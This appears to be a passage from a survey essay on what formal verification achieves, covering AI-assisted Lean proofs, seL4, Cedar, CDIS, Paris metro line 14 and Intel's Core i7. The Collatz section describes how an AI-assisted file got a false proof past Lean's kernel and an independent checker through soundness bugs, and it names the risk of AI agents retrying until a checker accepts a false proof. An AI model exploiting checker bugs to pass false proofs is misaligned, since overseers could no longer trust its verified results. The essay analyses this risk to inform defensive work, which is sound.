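The theorem in question concerns a table that a Zstandard decompressor builds before it decodes anything. The decoder is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state stands for a symbol, and tells the decoder how many bits to read and what number to add to them to get the next state. In an example with 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, the symbol B has five:

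| State | Bits to read | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0–1 |
| 15 | 1 | 2–3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4–7 |
| 5 | 2 | 8–11 |
| 8 | 2 | 12–15 |

The five ranges cover all 16 states without overlapping. The theorem establishes that this is true for every symbol in use, that the table has the right size, that each symbol has the right number of states, and that no step leads outside the table.

This excludes far more wrong programs than a round trip does, but a wrong table can still satisfy it. If a bug swapped the complete entries for states 2 and 3, the ranges would still fit together and all four parts of the theorem would hold, but the decoder would read B where other programs had written a different symbol. ImperialViolet also tested the table against the three examples in the Zstandard standard, which should catch a mistake like that. The AI models had to rewrite some of the table-building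 code before they could prove anything, because its style was hard for Lean's proof tools to handle.

Other projects have used AI for larger proofs. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), one person directed a group of coding agents that ported CompCert from Coq to Lean in about six weeks. The paper explains that giving each agent its own module did not make their work independent, because the definitions and proofs depend so much on one another. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents worked on existing C code from another compression library. Over 1,595 sessions, they proved 22 theorems about the safety and correctness of parts of its decoder. The work also exposed a case of undefined behavior in the code.

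People kept control of the specifications in the liblzma project. In De Moura's slides, people likewise read a formal statement and confirm that it says what they meant. When proofs take less work, a team can verify more of its code, as CompCert's developers did with their front end, but somebody then has more specifications to read. That person also needs to know that the proof checker will reject a bad proof, even if an AI has searched hard for one the checker would accept.

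### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In the May slides, de Moura called the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, "the one thing they can't fake", where "they" are AI agents trained by reinforcement learning. The kernel is separate from the runtime, which executes compiled programs. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a file, produced with AI assistance, containing a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted.

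The conjecture is about a procedure that takes any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have believed for nearly a century that every starting number eventually leads to 1, but nobody has proved it. Kumar's file contained an invalid disproof, which Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel.

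De Moura explained the bug in a postmortem, which skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length. A programmer defines a data type in Lean by listing the ways to build its values. The definition can be nested, such as a tree whose branches each hold a list of smaller trees. To check a nested definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the definition contained a parameter that the values never use, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked what the programmer had put there. A programmer could put in a nonsensical expression and use it to derive a contradiction.

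Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, as in the Ed25519 example for hax. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1. Lean reported that the proof relied on no axioms, even with its strictest checking switched on.

An ordinary definition would not trigger this bug, because Lean's frontend, which processes what a user types, checks the parameter and rejects invalid input. Kumar's file bypassed the frontend with a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and can send definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura concludes that the implementation was wrong and that Lean's underlying logic is sound. The theorems about lean-zip are therefore unlikely to depend on the bug, and Morrison could easily confirm this by rechecking them with a repaired kernel.

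On July 28 Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later. Brossard's advisory of August 2 says that no stable release contained the fix, but the Lean (2026) release notes show that version 4.32.2, dated July 28, included it.

The bug was in a fairly new part of the kernel. *Lean4Lean* says that nobody ever reported a bug of this kind in Lean 3. Some then appeared in Lean 4, whose developers had extended the kernel for speed, including by adding nested types. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such bugs too.

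### Two checkers with two different bugs

Lean users can recheck a proof with an independent program, and Kumar's proof had also passed one of these, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameter that the official kernel ignored, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. When an expression took a field out of a data structure, that version did not confirm that the structure was of the right type. Kumar's proof contained an error of this kind, so the old version accepted it.

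The current version of nanoda already had a fix for this. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. De Moura still considers independent checking effective, since the false proof needed two separate bugs to succeed, but he says users need current versions of both programs.

His argument works better for accidental mistakes than for deliberate attempts to fool the checkers. If an accidental mistake had a one in a thousand chance of getting past each checker, and the checkers failed independently, it would have a one in a million chance of getting past both. Those odds don't apply to a proof designed to pass both. Kumar believes the nanoda bug became public just before his disproof by coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that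 AI models had simply become good enough to find such bugs.

Monniaux and Boulmé were considering accidents when they discounted the risk to CompCert from bugs in Coq. An AI agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof poses a different risk, because it may find a bug that lets a false proof through. Brossard reports that de Moura commented after the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening." A false theorem about a compression library would also attract far less suspicion than a claimed solution to a famous problem.

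The kernel bug is both an introduced defect and an evidence defect. AI is also helping to remove such bugs. On July 22, three days before Kumar published his file, Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.1. Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, would have stopped a proof that used Hulin's bug, but it did not stop Kumar's proof, which used a different one. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.34.0, from September 14, list fixes for three more soundness problems, which AI adversarial testing had found.

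The Lean FRO now wants every user to recheck proofs routinely. Its roadmap includes a single command that checks a proof with all the kernels that come with Lean, including new ones that separate teams will have developed independently.

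## seL4 and Cedar: defects found by doing the proof

Csmith, CrashMonkey and the lean-zip fuzzers searched finished software, so their results don't show how many defects the developers had already found and removed while proving it correct. Developers did publish that count for seL4, an operating-system kernel, and for Cedar, an Amazon language for writing rules about who may do what in an application.

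A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can bring down every program on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only the work that needs this access and leaves the rest, including most device drivers, to ordinary programs. A program can use memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that grants the right to do so. The first verified version of seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

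### Three descriptions of one kernel

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification states what each call to the kernel does. The design, called the executable specification, adds the data structures and algorithms. The C code runs on the machine. The team wrote the design as a prototype in Haskell and ran ordinary programs on it in a hardware simulator. A tool translated the prototype into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, and programmers rewrote the prototype by hand in C.

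The levels differ in how they describe the scheduler, which decides which program runs next. The abstract specification allows it to pick any program that is ready to run. The design requires it to search a set of queues from highest priority to lowest. The C code implements this search with pointers and arrays.

The team proved that each level refines the one above it, meaning that the lower level never does anything the upper one doesn't allow. Let s be a state of the C program and σ a state of the design, and write R(σ, s) when the two match. For every step s → s′ that the C program can take from a matching state, the proof has to supply a step of the design that keeps them matched:

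R(σ, s) and s → s′ imply that there is a σ′ with σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).

The same argument connects the design to the abstract specification, so the C code refines that specification too. The proof allows user programs to change any memory they can access in any way, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always returns from a call.

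In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of startup code were correct. It also assumed that the kernel correctly managed the processor's caches, the small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team could by then compare the compiled program with the C code automatically. This removed the need to trust the compiler for one version of GCC at a moderate optimization level, but the other assumptions remained.

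### Defects in the C code, the design and the specification

The two papers give the same figures for what the team changed along the way.

| Activity | Result |
|---|---|
| Student projects and a port to x86 processors | 16 defects in the C code |
| Proof that the design meets the abstract specification | About 300 changes to the specification and 200 to the design, roughly half of them because of bugs |
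| Proof that the C code meets the design | 144 more defects in the C code |

The team made further changes, including 54 in the C code, only to simplify the proof. In a set of slides, Heiser (2009), a member of the project, gave a total of 460 bugs: 160 in C, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. The figure for C evidently includes the 16 found in use. The design and specification figures add up to about 300, but half of 500 changes is 250, so the total was probably between 410 and 460.

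Most of the mistakes in the C code were simple. Programmers had made typing errors, misread the design or failed to update every place a change affected. On ARM processors, for example, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting. The C code tested for 255 nearly everywhere, but in one place it tested for zero. The design had deeper problems, such as missing checks on what a user program passed to the kernel and an operation that briefly broke a property other code relied on. Klein and colleagues write that many of the bugs, including simple ones, could crash the kernel or create a security hole.

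The roughly 300 bugs in the design and the C code would probably have existed without a proof. Verification introduced the 150 or so in the specification, since without it there would have been no formal specification to get wrong. That is about one introduced defect for every two that the team removed from the kernel. But the team found and corrected the specification bugs during the same proof, because a wrong specification doesn't match a correct design. The relocation thesis depends on how many introduced defects were left at the end, and these could only be mistakes that the specification shared with the code or that concerned something the proof assumed.

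Klein and colleagues accept that the kernel may have "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". In 2009 they answered that the specification was a third of the size of the C code and easier to reason about. In 2014 they had a better answer, having proved that the specification itself enforces security properties, for example that one program cannot change another's memory without permission. This partly answers Lipton's question about who proves the specification, but somebody still has to decide whether the security properties are the right ones.

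To prove confidentiality, the team had to replace the scheduler, because its choice of which program to run next could reveal information about other programs. The team dealt with other leaks by requiring users to configure the system in a way that closes them. Users learned from the proof which configurations were safe, but Klein and colleagues note that, apart from the few changes to the code, it made the kernel no more secure.

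The seL4 researchers also found problems that the theorem did not cover. Their definition of correctness put no limit on time, and when they first calculated how long the kernel could delay an urgent interrupt, the result was about one second. That was for a kernel meant for uses such as medical implants and aircraft. After several redesigns, the calculated maximum fell to 481 microseconds.

### Would testing have found the same defects?

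Comparing 16 defects with 144 probably makes testing look worse than it was. The 16 came from student projects and porting work, not a systematic test campaign, and the programmers had spent only about two person-months on the C code. Without a planned proof, the team would have kept testing, and users would later have reported failures. Many of the 144 defects were typing errors of the sort that good tests often catch. The verifiers removed them from fairly new code, so the count doesn't show how many defects would have remained in a mature kernel.

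During the proof, Klein and colleagues found a surprisingly large number of simple typing errors in the design, which they describe as relatively well tested. From this they cautiously suggest that normal testing misses not only subtle bugs but also more of the obvious ones than people expect. That is a reasonable reading, but they give no figures for how much of the design the tests exercised.

The fast path is a better test. It is a short, heavily optimized piece of C code that handles the most common kind of message between programs. In 2009 the team published a time of 224 processor cycles per message, before anyone had verified the code. When the team later verified it, they found a few defects in rare cases, and adding the missing checks raised the time to 259 cycles. Experienced kernel developers had written, run and measured this code without noticing the defects. After further optimization,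 the verified fast path took 227 cycles, and the best unverified one took 188.

Something similar happened with seL4's largest recent addition, support for mixed-criticality systems, in which important and less important programs share a processor. Users could build the kernel with this feature before a proof of it existed. In 2026 the company Proofcraft completed the correctness proof for 64-bit RISC-V processors and was working on one for 64-bit Arm. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) attributes a number of that version's fixes to these two proofs. It does not say which ones, but the fixes listed for this feature include a missing check on a queue and error reports that lacked information about the fault, defects that had survived ordinary use of the released code.

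The fast path and the mixed-criticality work show that verification finds defects that remain after skilled developers have written and used the code. But none of this is a controlled comparison, which would need a second team to spend as much effort testing the same code.

### Cost per line and per defect

Klein and colleagues estimated how much work each part of the project took.

| Work | Person-years |
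|---|---|
| Design and C code | 2.2 |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the design meets the specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code meets the design | 3 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |

The proof therefore took about nine times as much work as the kernel. Excluding the tools, which other projects can reuse, it took two or three person-weeks for each defect removed from the design or the C code. That would be a lot of work if finding bugs were the only purpose, but the team also got the theorem, which fixing bugs cannot provide.

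The kernel and proof cost $362 per line of code. The team expected a second, similar kernel to cost $127 per line, and about twice as much in total as one built by ordinary methods with no special assurance. The 2009 paper also compared the project with the industry's rule of thumb for a high level of security certification, which it gave as $10,000 per line, or $87 million for seL4. The 2014 paper corrects this to $1,000 per line and calls the earlier figure an embarrassing typo. The corrected total is $8.7 million, so verification is still cheaper, but by a much smaller factor.

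Changing the kernel takes extra work because someone has to repair the proof. A new call that combined a few existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. The team also added a kind of capability that a program can use only once, to reply to a message. That change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and the repairs took about a person-year. Developers of a verified kernel may therefore decide against a useful change, or release it without a proof. However, Klein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that a verified kernel no longer needs one common type of change, fixing implementation bugs.

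### Since the release

Developers have fixed bugs in seL4 since then, but mostly in versions that the proofs don't cover. Users can configure the kernel for many processors and turn features on or off. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists seven configurations with proofs: three for 32-bit Arm, two for 64-bit RISC-V, and one each for 64-bit Arm and 64-bit x86. These proofs don't all cover the same properties. For example, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the proof of correct compilation exists for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, so users of other processors still have to trust the compiler. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that users who download seL4 don't necessarily have a verified kernel.

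The next table lists security fixes from the notes for version 16 and two earlier sets, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) and *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025).

| Version | Defect | In a verified configuration? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Null pointer when passing an interrupt to a virtual processor | No (Arm, several cores) | Kernel crash |
| 14 | Wrong records of virtual processors | No (x86) | Kernel crash |
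| 16 | Jump to an address chosen by an attacker after a virtual machine fails to start | No (x86) | Attacker's code runs in the kernel |
| 16 | No check that memory is still accessible before cache maintenance | Yes (32-bit Arm) | Kernel crash |
| 16 | One register not saved when switching between programs | Yes (Arm) | One guest operating system can alter a value in another |

The defects in unverified configurations include the null pointer and the uncontrolled jump, errors that the theorem rules out where it applies. Since people from the same project maintain both verified and unverified configurations, this is some evidence that the proof makes a difference. But all three defects were in support for virtual machines, which is complicated on any kernel, and according to the notes for version 13, nobody had thoroughly tested that configuration.

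The missing cache check is the most serious defect in the table for anyone relying on the proof. A program could make a block of memory accessible, then remove the table that the processor needs to find it, while still holding a capability for the block. If the program then asked the kernel to do cache maintenance on the block, the kernel used an address that no longer worked, and the whole system crashed. Before the fix, every version for 32-bit Arm had this defect unless the kernel ran in the processor's virtualization mode. The source code had been public for almost twelve years by the time of the fix.

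The theorem rules out kernel crashes only if its assumptions hold, and one assumption was that the kernel uses cache operations correctly. In 2009 Klein and colleagues wrote that they relied on traditional testing for these operations. They also suggested adding conditions to the C code that would require a proof that each use was correct. A condition requiring the memory to be accessible would probably have exposed the defect. It is most likely a surviving defect, since a programmer can forget this check in any kernel. Missing checks on requests from user programs were among the most common bugs the verifiers found in the design, though they could not find this one.

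The unsaved register is similar, because switching between programs depends on assembly code that the proof assumes is correct. Both defects were at the boundary of what was proved, as in Verdi and CompCert, but here that boundary was an assumption about the processor rather than separate code for the network or disk.

Startup code has needed repairs too. Version 16 added checks on a table of hardware information that a PC's firmware passes to the kernel, and corrected how the kernel reads such tables. Hardware doesn't always match the formal model either. On one development board, Klein and colleagues often saw interrupts that the kernel had switched off. Under the model these could not occur, so the code that handled them seemed useless and a programmer would be tempted to delete it. De Millo and colleagues called this temptation the Titanic effect. Klein and colleagues noted that one can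 instead change the model to include the faulty behavior and then prove that the kernel handles it. They also pointed out that the confidentiality proof barely covers timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes.

Later in 2026, the project audited the code its proofs do not cover in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes version 17 as the result and thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. If developers had neglected this code because of the proof, an audit is the obvious remedy. The number of known defects in this code will also rise simply because people have started to look there.

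### Attackers inside the helicopter

A kernel is only a small part of a working system, and most of the other parts have no proof. The US defense research agency DARPA tested whole systems in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. DARPA also employed a red team of security experts to try to break in.

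By DARPA's account, the red team could take over the original aircraft at the start of the program. It then spent six weeks on the rebuilt quadcopter, with full access to the source code, and found no security flaws. In a 2015 test on the helicopter, the attackers started with control of a Linux system on the same computer as more critical software, with seL4 keeping the two apart. They could do what they liked inside Linux but could not get out of it or disturb the flight.

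The kernel's proof does not account for all of this, because the engineers had also divided the software into separate parts, written new components in languages that prevent memory errors, and made the aircraft reject commands that did not come from its operator. Any of these changes would have made an attack harder, even without a verified kernel. Six weeks without a break-in is also limited evidence. On 32-bit Arm computers, seL4 lacked the cache check throughout those years.

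The helicopter test shows why a count of defects can be a poor measure of what verification achieves. Linux has millions of lines of unverified code, and the engineers didn't remove its bugs. Those bugs might have hidden any improvement in a count of every defect on the helicopter before and after the rebuild. But a bug in Linux could do much less harm after the rebuild, because an attacker who exploited it still had no access to the flight controls. This protection depends on the configuration as well as the kernel. If an engineer had given Linux a capability to write to the flight computer's memory, seL4 would have correctly allowed it to do so.

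### Cedar's model and its production code

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how Amazon's developers used a method called verification-guided development. They wrote a short, readable model of Cedar in Lean and proved theorems about it, including that a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it. They wrote the production version, which Cedar's users run, separately in Rust so that it would be fast and easy to maintain. They chose not to prove anything about this version and instead used random tests to check that it behaves like the model.

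Suppose an application has one rule that lets Alice view the photos in an album and another that forbids anyone but the owner to view private photos. A test of the two versions works like this:

1. A generator invents a set of rules, some users and photos, and a request such as "Alice wants to view photo 12".
2. The Lean model and the Rust program each decide whether to allow the request.
3. The test compares the two decisions.
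4. If they differ, a developer finds out which version is wrong and corrects it.

The developers call this differential random testing. It works like Csmith's comparison of C compilers, except that one of the two versions has proven properties, which makes a disagreement easier to interpret. As with Csmith, the generator has to produce mostly sensible input, or the tests would rarely reach the code that makes decisions.

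Some parts of the Rust program have no counterpart in the model. The developers used property-based testing for these parts, which checks whether a general statement holds for many random inputs. For example, they tested whether printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule.

While working on the proofs, the developers found and fixed four bugs, all in the validator. The validator checks rules before anyone uses them and rejects those that could fail with a type error, such as by comparing a number with text. The two kinds of random testing led to another 21 fixes in various parts of Cedar. According to the paper, these methods caught subtle defects that code reviews and ordinary unit tests had missed.

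The tests covered the whole product, including parts the developers had not modeled, while the proofs covered only the model. The figures of four and 21 therefore don't mean that testing was five times as effective as proof. Some of the 21 fixes also depended on the verification work, because the differential tests needed the model to run.

The differential tests would probably also have missed the four bugs in the validator. If the developers had misunderstood which rules are safe and built the same mistake into both versions, the two would have agreed on every input. Property-based tests might have found them, for example by generating rules that the validator accepts and running them to see whether any fail. But the generator would have had to produce a combination of rule and data that caused a failure, whereas a proof must cover every combination.

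No theorem connects Cedar's Rust program to the model, so random tests could miss a mistake that, like the one in Wayne's addition function, affects only one input in many billions. The developers accept this risk. In seL4, the proof extends to the C code, so such a mistake would have made the proof fail.

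## Air traffic control, a metro line and a processor: defect records of whole projects

The seL4 and Cedar teams counted the defects they found while writing proofs. A count that continues through testing and into use is more direct evidence of whether the total fell. Three industrial projects have such records: a British air traffic information system, a driverless metro line in Paris and an Intel processor.

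### How Praxis designed CDIS

CDIS shows air traffic controllers in London the arriving and departing flights, the weather and the state of airport equipment. The company Praxis delivered it in 1992 as nearly 200,000 lines of C, and controllers began using it in autumn 1993. Praxis then opened its fault records to outside researchers to find out how formal methods had affected the code. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997) reported the results in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, and Finney's 1998 thesis at City University in London sets out the figures and their weaknesses.

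Praxis's engineers specified the core of the system in a notation based on VDM, a mathematical language for describing data and the operations on it. They then designed the parts of the program in different ways:

- the application modules in VDM;
- the processes that run side by side as finite state machines, which list the states a process can be in and the events that move it from one to another;
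- the local network software in VDM and CCS, a notation for processes that exchange messages;
- the user interface informally.

The CDIS engineers proved very little, and nobody tried to show formally that the design met the specification. Engineers did attempt some correctness proofs for the network software and found an error in how processes interact, which Finney believes testing would have missed. CDIS is therefore mainly evidence about writing formal specifications rather than proving that code meets them.

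### Fault rates before and after delivery

The researchers used about 3,000 fault reports from roughly the two years before delivery, after discarding about 900 that were duplicates or described no real problem. They counted the changes programmers made to each module in response. The table gives the results as Finney reports them.

| Design method | Lines of code | Changes per 1,000 lines before delivery | Faults per module in unit tests | Changes per 1,000 lines after delivery |
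|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDM | 61,061 | 25.2 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| State machines | 19,064 | 13.6 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| VDM and CCS | 22,201 | 9.1 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| All formal | 102,326 | 19.6 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Informal | 78,278 | 21.0 | 0.70 | 1.61 |

(Finney's own table of changes after delivery swaps some figures between the first and third rows. The arithmetic works only as shown here.)

Before delivery, the formally designed code needed almost as many changes per line as the informal code. After delivery, the informal code needed nearly three times as many per line as the formal code. Programmers made 185 changes in that period, 126 of them in the informal code. If the changes had been spread evenly across all the code, about 80 would have been in the informal code. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

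Over the two periods combined, the formal code had 20.1 changes per 1,000 lines and the informal code had 22.6, a difference of only 11%. The timing of the changes differed more. About 3% of the changes to formal code came after delivery, compared with 7% for informal code. So formal design may have caused some defects to be found earlier, rather than moving them to another part of the program. This is a benefit because defects fixed before delivery don't affect air traffic controllers.

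### Why Pfleeger and Hatton hesitated

Praxis used formal design mostly for the critical modules, not at random, and gave those modules to its best developers. The informal code was largely the user interface, where people quickly notice faults such as a wrong label. A wrong calculation may show up only with an unusual combination of flights. The data end in June 1994, after less than a year of operational use, which increases the bias in favour of the formal code.

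The teams also differed in size, and Praxis tested their code differently. For example, it tested the network software end to end but used a separate test program for the informal code. The difference in unit-test faults may therefore partly reflect how hard each test was to pass.

But the comparison may understate the effect of the formal specification. An audit of the finished code found unusually simple modules with few dependencies on one another, in the informal parts as well as the formal ones. The researchers thought this probably resulted from the formal specification. If so, the specification also improved the code in the comparison group.

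Comparisons with other companies' software are less useful. Finney compares the rate of 0.58 for only the formal parts of CDIS with rates collected by Hatton, which range from 1.4 faults per 1,000 lines for a language parser to 30 for an IBM project. The rate for the whole of CDIS is 1.0 counting changes, or 1.5 counting the 273 problems that users and engineers recorded after delivery. Praxis had also tested CDIS very thoroughly, under a contract that required unit tests to run every statement. Anthony Hall, who led the development, later published a chart in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* that shows another Praxis project with 0.04 defects per 1,000 lines, against industry averages between 1.05 and 7.50. Hall advocates formal methods, and the projects behind those averages built different software.

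Finney concludes that the study provides no quantitative evidence that formal design alone produces better code, which is fair. Finney also concludes that high reliability takes formal specification, inspection and good testing together. The data don't establish this, because Praxis inspected and tested all of CDIS, so nobody could observe the effect of leaving out one of the three. Tian (2014), in the course slides *Empirical Software Engineering*, calls the study inconclusive overall but with some indications in favor of formal methods, which is probably the best short summary.

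### One gateway, two teams

Finney also reports a small British Aerospace trial that, unlike CDIS, had a second team building the same program by ordinary methods. The program was a trusted gateway, a device that reads messages passing between two computer systems, checks their security markings and sends each message out through the right port. The two teams worked from the same customer requirements and had no contact with each other about the project. One team used the company's normal process, and the other added formal specifications in VDM to that process, again without proofs.

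At the start, one engineer on each team analyzed the requirements and could question a group that played the customer. The engineer writing the formal specification asked about 60 questions and the other about 40. Each asked about 24 questions on what the gateway should do. The extra questions were mostly about data (roughly 19 versus 4) and exceptional cases (8 versus 3).

One of these questions exposed an exceptional case that the requirements had left out. The formal team designed for it, but the conventional team missed it, even in its reviews. The defect appeared only when the organizers ran each team's tests on the other team's program. According to the organizers, the conventional team would otherwise have delivered the program with the defect. Repairing it that late raised a standard measure of the code's complexity from 10 to 74.

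This is a clear example of a defect that one program had and a comparable program lacked, but it is only one defect, found by one engineer. A more careful engineer might have asked the same question without VDM. The organizers also assigned engineers with different experience to the design stage, which weakens the later comparisons.

IBM made a much larger claim for CICS, its widely used transaction-processing software, reporting that code specified in Z, another formal notation, had about 2.5 times fewer customer problems than other code in the first eight months after release. Finney found the claim hard to assess because the graph behind it had no scale on its vertical axis. The comparison code also probably included hundreds of thousands of older lines that customers had used heavily for years, while some of the 37,000 lines specified in Z implemented new features that few customers had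 tried yet.

### Line 14 of the Paris metro

Line 14 opened in 1998 with driverless trains, so software has to keep them apart. Its developers wrote the safety-critical part with the B method, in which engineers prove a program correct as they build it. Like seL4's developers, they refined an abstract model in steps. They continued until a tool could translate the model into ordinary code. At each step, another tool generated proof obligations, the statements that engineers had to prove for the refinement to hold.

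Suppose the abstract model allows a train to enter a section of track only if the section is empty. A more detailed version might check whether a stored value is "free" or "occupied". One proof obligation would be to show that the value is never "free" while a train is in the section. Unlike CDIS, the metro software had proofs at every step from the model to the program.

The developers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B models, and a tool translated them into 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. The developers report that nobody has found a bug in this code since they finished the proof, either in functional, integration and on-site tests or in operation. As a rough comparison, 86,000 lines would have needed about 50 changes after delivery at the rate for CDIS's formally designed code.

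The Paris transport operator, RATP, also had its own team to validate the system. If the developers had neglected ordinary mistakes because of the proof, several groups had a chance to find them.

However, the people making the claim had an interest in it. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) credits the B method with more than 25 years of reliable operation, but CLEARSY develops and distributes the main B tool, and its statement does not include a list of reported or investigated faults. It quotes an RATP official who in 1998 called the software "almost perfect the first time", which is weaker than a claim of zero defects. The number of defects also depends on what counts as a bug. If a model left out a necessary rule and the program followed the model exactly, the developers might have recorded a change in requirements instead.

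Nobody built a second version of line 14 without proofs for comparison, and careful engineering with heavy testing can also produce a long record without disasters. An aviation software standard introduced in 1992 relied mainly on testing, and for about two decades nobody attributed a fatal accident to software that had implemented its requirements incorrectly, though deaths are a much cruder measure than bugs. The metro record supports the claim that proved code can be extremely reliable, but we can't estimate from it how many defects the proofs removed.

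Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of formal methods at RATP*, lists two usual drawbacks of formal methods: they require rare skills, and they cover only application software or hardware. Operators still need other evidence for the rest of the system.

When RATP converted line 1 to driverless operation, using software developed in the same way, it also paid for an outside check. CLEARSY reread the models and generated Ada code, replayed the proof, validated the tests and examined the rules developers had added to help the prover. Such rules carry the same risk as the `assume!` lines in hax, and replaying the proof guards against skipped proofs like those in libcrux.

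More recent accounts of industrial projects often consist of testimony. *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024) collects statements from people in Europe, Asia and the Americas whose projects used formal methods, in fields well beyond safety-critical systems. These statements show that companies find the methods worth paying for, but testimony from satisfied engineers is no substitute for fault counts.

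### Intel drops a stage of testing

A processor is hardware, but its designers first describe it in code, and mistakes that reach the chip are expensive to correct. Intel engineers divide this code into large parts called clusters. The execution cluster does the arithmetic and other data processing for every instruction. In the Core i7, it implemented more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps that make up each instruction.

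Intel normally tests a cluster in three stages before making a chip. Engineers try easy inputs, then hard ones, and then run random tests until they have covered a long list of interesting situations. For the Core i7's execution cluster, they ran plenty of easy tests and a moderate number of hard ones, but replaced the random coverage tests entirely with proof (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*). They still simulated the whole chip.

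Earlier Intel projects had mostly added proof to a full program of testing. This made the value of proof hard to see, because good testing finds most of the bugs first and so gets most of the credit. Engineers also could not save much testing by proving a few features. They would still have to exercise those features in tests, because they test the situations they can think of partly in the hope of hitting problems they have not thought of.

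### Simulating with symbols

An instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, far too many to test. Intel's engineers used symbolic simulation, which applies the approach of Amazon's SAW tool to circuits. It calculates a formula for each output wire. When a circuit adds two numbers, for example, the lowest bit of the sum should be 1 exactly when the lowest bits of the inputs differ. If the simulator's formula for that bit matches this rule, the bit is right for every input.

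For each microinstruction, the engineers proved a statement of this form:

D and E and I imply w = f(s)

Here s is the circuit's input data, w is the result the circuit writes back, and f is the specification. D contains the basic conditions for running the instruction, E contains assumptions about what other clusters do, and I contains assumptions about the cluster's own internal state. The engineers proved the internal assumptions separately, using a list of about 800 properties that the circuit always preserves.

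They could not prove the assumptions in E within one cluster, because those assumptions depended on neighboring clusters. A tool translated the assumptions into automatic checks, which ran during simulations of the whole chip and reported any signal from another cluster that the proof had ruled out. Many assumptions needed correction. Verdi's developers had no comparable check on their assumption about network reads.

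The project took about 20 person-years. Five to eight people worked on it at any time, which was similar to a normal testing team for a cluster or slightly larger. Each night the engineers rechecked a sample of the proofs against the changing design, and each week they rechecked all of them.

### The five bugs that the proofs missed

Three bugs in the execution cluster reached the first manufactured chips, and Intel had to fix them before it could sell the processor. Simulation of the whole chip caught two more before manufacture.

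| Bug | Where it appeared | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal when storing negative infinity | Silicon | The specification left this case open |
| One thread's setting overwrote another's | Silicon | Engineers had not yet verified this logic |
| Wrong type of error for certain memory accesses | Silicon | The agreed protocol between two clusters was itself wrong |
| Precision flag raised when it should not be | Whole-chip simulation | Code and specification had both missed the same design change |
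| Reading a constant corrupted the next comparison | Whole-chip simulation | Engineers had not yet verified this logic |

For the precision flag, the programmers and the verifiers had both reused material from an earlier processor without updating it. The code and the specification were therefore not independent, a problem De Millo and colleagues had warned about.

These five bugs are also the best available evidence on neglected defects, because Intel dropped tests in favor of proof. The two in unverified logic are good candidates, since the engineers had given up the coverage tests but the proofs meant to replace them were not ready in time. Kaivola and colleagues think that comparing the specifications with the reference model used in testing would have exposed at least two of the other three. Coverage tests use the same model, so they might have caught those two bugs if they had reached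 the right cases. So up to four of the five could be neglected defects.

Kaivola and colleagues write that no failure in their method let a bug through. That is true of the finished proofs, but the method also included scheduling, and cancelling a test before its replacement is ready leaves a gap. The team had used ordinary tests as a temporary backup in some areas where proofs were late. The same precaution might have caught the two bugs in unverified logic.

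Yet the execution cluster had the fewest bugs in silicon of any cluster in the design. This is a good measure because every cluster faced the same very demanding search once the chips were made. Before manufacture, engineers could simulate the whole chip at only two or three clock cycles per second, while the real processor ran at 2.66 billion. All their simulation covered no more than a few minutes of one real chip's running time. With real chips, they could run far more software through every cluster and find bugs that simulation had been too slow to reach.

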